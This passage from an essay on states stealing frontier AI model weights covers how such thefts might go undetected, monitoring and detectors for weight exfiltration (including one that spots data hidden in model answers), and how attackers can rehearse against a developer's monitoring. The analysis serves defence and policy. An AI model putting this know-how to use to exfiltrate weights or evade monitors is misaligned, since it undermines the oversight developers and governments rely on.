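Chinese companies already try to hide distillation, a less serious kind of copying than stealing weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that obscure which country a request comes from. The companies also remove identifying information from their requests. American agencies detected the campaigns anyway, but someone running stolen weights on their own computers would send no requests to detect.

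The remaining way to detect a theft is to learn what the thief's government knows, which is how most of the historical compromises came to light. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, recommends that American intelligence agencies look for foreign attempts against AI developers and quickly share what they learn. A developer cannot gather this intelligence itself, so its chance of detecting theft by a state depends partly on how much its government finds out and is willing to share.

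### Ageing weights and scarce computing power

Weights lose value as newer models appear. If Chinese developers would reach the same level six or seven months later anyway, a stolen copy of today's best released model saves them at most that much time, and less the longer the theft takes. Banerjee doubts that a thief could sell such a model for much if free models are only a couple of months behind it.

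However, an intruder who stays in the network can keep taking newer models, as John Walker kept selling newer key lists. Some of those models may not be public yet, and both Banerjee and The Cipher Brief consider unreleased models more valuable targets. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster. A rival that stole it could in principle do six months of research in about five weeks and use the results to build a better model.

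The rival would need enough computing power to do this. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A shortage of chips might therefore limit a thief of weights, as a shortage of plutonium limited the Soviet bomb programme. But running a model for a few thousand military hackers takes far fewer chips than running a chatbot for hundreds of millions of users. A chip shortage would most hinder uses that require many copies of the model at once, which probably include automated research.

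Aschenbrenner accepts part of this objection. He wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not help China much, but that he was worried about future models. The ageing of models and the scarcity of chips reduce the harm from a theft and may make spies less eager to attempt one, but they don't make an owner more likely to notice one.

### AI tools for attackers and defenders

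Companies already use AI models to test their networks for weaknesses, and the same skills help intruders. The Cipher Brief cites an evaluation in which a model took more than 246 actions to break into a simulated copy of the network of Equifax, an American credit company that hackers breached in 2017. Anthropic thinks attackers' tools are currently improving faster than defenders'.

AI could help defenders more with detection. An AI system could read every entry in a company's logs every day, which would be far too much work for a security team. It could also review old logs, if the company still has them.

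However, developers now run many AI agents inside their networks. These agents do odd things for innocent reasons, so a thief's activity stands out less. An attacker with similar AI tools can also practise against the kind of monitoring a developer is likely to use. The balance probably differs between companies, and a developer could measure its own by staging thefts before and after it adds the new tools.

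### Brundage's case against pessimism

Brundage's early 2025 essay argues against people he calls "security doomers", who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with them that security is hard and expensive, that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that competing companies will not do enough on their own. He also thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, since people can carry them in their heads.

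He is more hopeful about weights because the files are huge, few people need direct access to them, and engineers can restrict what passes through a data centre's cables. He points out that governments have protected nuclear weapons from thieves for decades while keeping them ready for use. Companies also protect the private keys behind secure websites, even though people worldwide rely on those keys every day and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

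For detecting theft, cryptographic keys are a closer comparison to model weights than warheads are, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place but has to take a warhead away. Microsoft did not notice when one of its signing keys was stolen.

Nevo told AI Frontiers about another difference between keys and weights. Cryptographers have spent decades learning how to let a system use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody yet has a comparably reliable way to put an AI model on the internet without risking that someone extracts its weights. Brundage thinks the known flaws of this kind are a solvable technical problem. Brundage may be right, but cryptographers earned their confidence by attacking one another's systems over those decades, and AI developers have had only a few years to do the same.

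Aschenbrenner and Brundage disagree less than the tone of their essays suggests. Aschenbrenner also warns against fatalism, because China had probably not yet made its greatest effort and American security only has to stay ahead of the effort China does make. Both thought the labs' security at the time would not stop a determined state, and both wanted the government to help. They disagree mainly over know-how, which Aschenbrenner thinks can be protected and urgently needs to be.

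Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme to secure them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Brundage wants well-funded testers to attack a data centre repeatedly before anyone trusts it. If they kept failing, that would be good evidence that the next attempted theft would also fail, but it would not show whether someone had already taken the weights before security improved.

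### Planning on a lead that may not exist

Suppose a government believes that its country's best AI is 12 months ahead of a rival's. It also thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival has stolen the weights without anyone noticing, which would cut the lead to two months. (These figures are invented.) The expected lead is

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9 months

But the lead is 12 months without a theft and two months with one, so the nine-month average never occurs. If the government spends nine months testing a powerful system before using it, its plan matches the average lead, but a theft would let the rival catch up seven months before the tests end. Without a theft, the tests would end with three months of the lead left.

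A slower plan could be better. The government might do the most important tests in the first two months and spread the rest over the next nine, which still fits within a 12-month lead. If the rival has the weights, the government will at least have finished the most important tests. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the lead for much the same reason. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none.

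Better security would also help. If it had cut the chance of an undetected theft from 30% to 10%, the expected lead would be 11 months, and the two-month case would be a third as likely. The government cannot get the same reassurance by comparing published models, because the estimate of six and a half months comes from test scores of known models and would miss a stolen model that a state was running in secret.

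Only the rival would know which case it was in. A government that bargained as if it had a year's lead could find its threats ignored and not understand why. The Cipher Brief warns that American leaders might not even learn that a powerful unreleased model exists until a foreign state has stolen it.

### What a calibrated claim would contain

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. The statement "We have no evidence that anyone has stolen our weights" cannot be judged this way because it contains no probability. It also leaves out which thieves the developer would have noticed.

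A detector's measured detection rate can depend heavily on which attacker it is tested against. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a detector that looks for data hidden in a model's answers and adds up weak signs over many answers. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm was capped in advance at 1%, provided normal traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate it. The tests simulated 1,000 runs of 250 answers for each of four models. Against an attacker who lacked one piece of secret information, the detector raised the alarm in every run, typically within 6 to 14 answers, so a report of this result alone could truthfully claim a 100% detection rate. Against an attacker who had that information, it caught every run in some settings and none in others, depending on the model and on how slowly the attacker worked.

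A better claim from a developer might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker and period | A leading state agency, between January and June |
| Probability of theft | 10% |
| Tested detection rate | Staff noticed 17 of 20 thefts staged by outsiders with the skills of a criminal group |
| Finding that would raise the probability | A foreign model responds to the secret passphrase |
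| Finding that would lower it | Outside investigators search all the transfer logs and find only the staged thefts |

The developer needs a basis for the 10%. It might have started at 18% and assumed that its staff would notice a state's theft only half the time, since a state is more skilful than the testers. If the staff noticed no theft, the probability would then fall to about 10%. Critics can dispute the assumption if the developer states it. If a state would evade the staff nine times out of ten, for example, the probability would fall only to about 16.5%.

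The developer should also write down beforehand how far each finding would move the estimated probability of theft. If the investigators' search would uncover 80% of real thefts, finding none would lower it from 10% to about 2%. A response to the passphrase would raise it to near certainty. Otherwise, investigators can easily explain away every sign, as the German investigators did, or count every sign as proof, as Angleton did.

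Publishing all of this could help a thief by revealing how often the staff miss something and which logs they check. A developer could instead give the full claim to a government agency or an independent auditor and publish only the attacker, the period and the probability. An auditor who collected such claims from several developers over many years could compare them with the thefts discovered later. This check would be slow, and it would be incomplete because some thefts would stay hidden, but it could still show if thefts that a developer rated 10% likely happened far more often than that.
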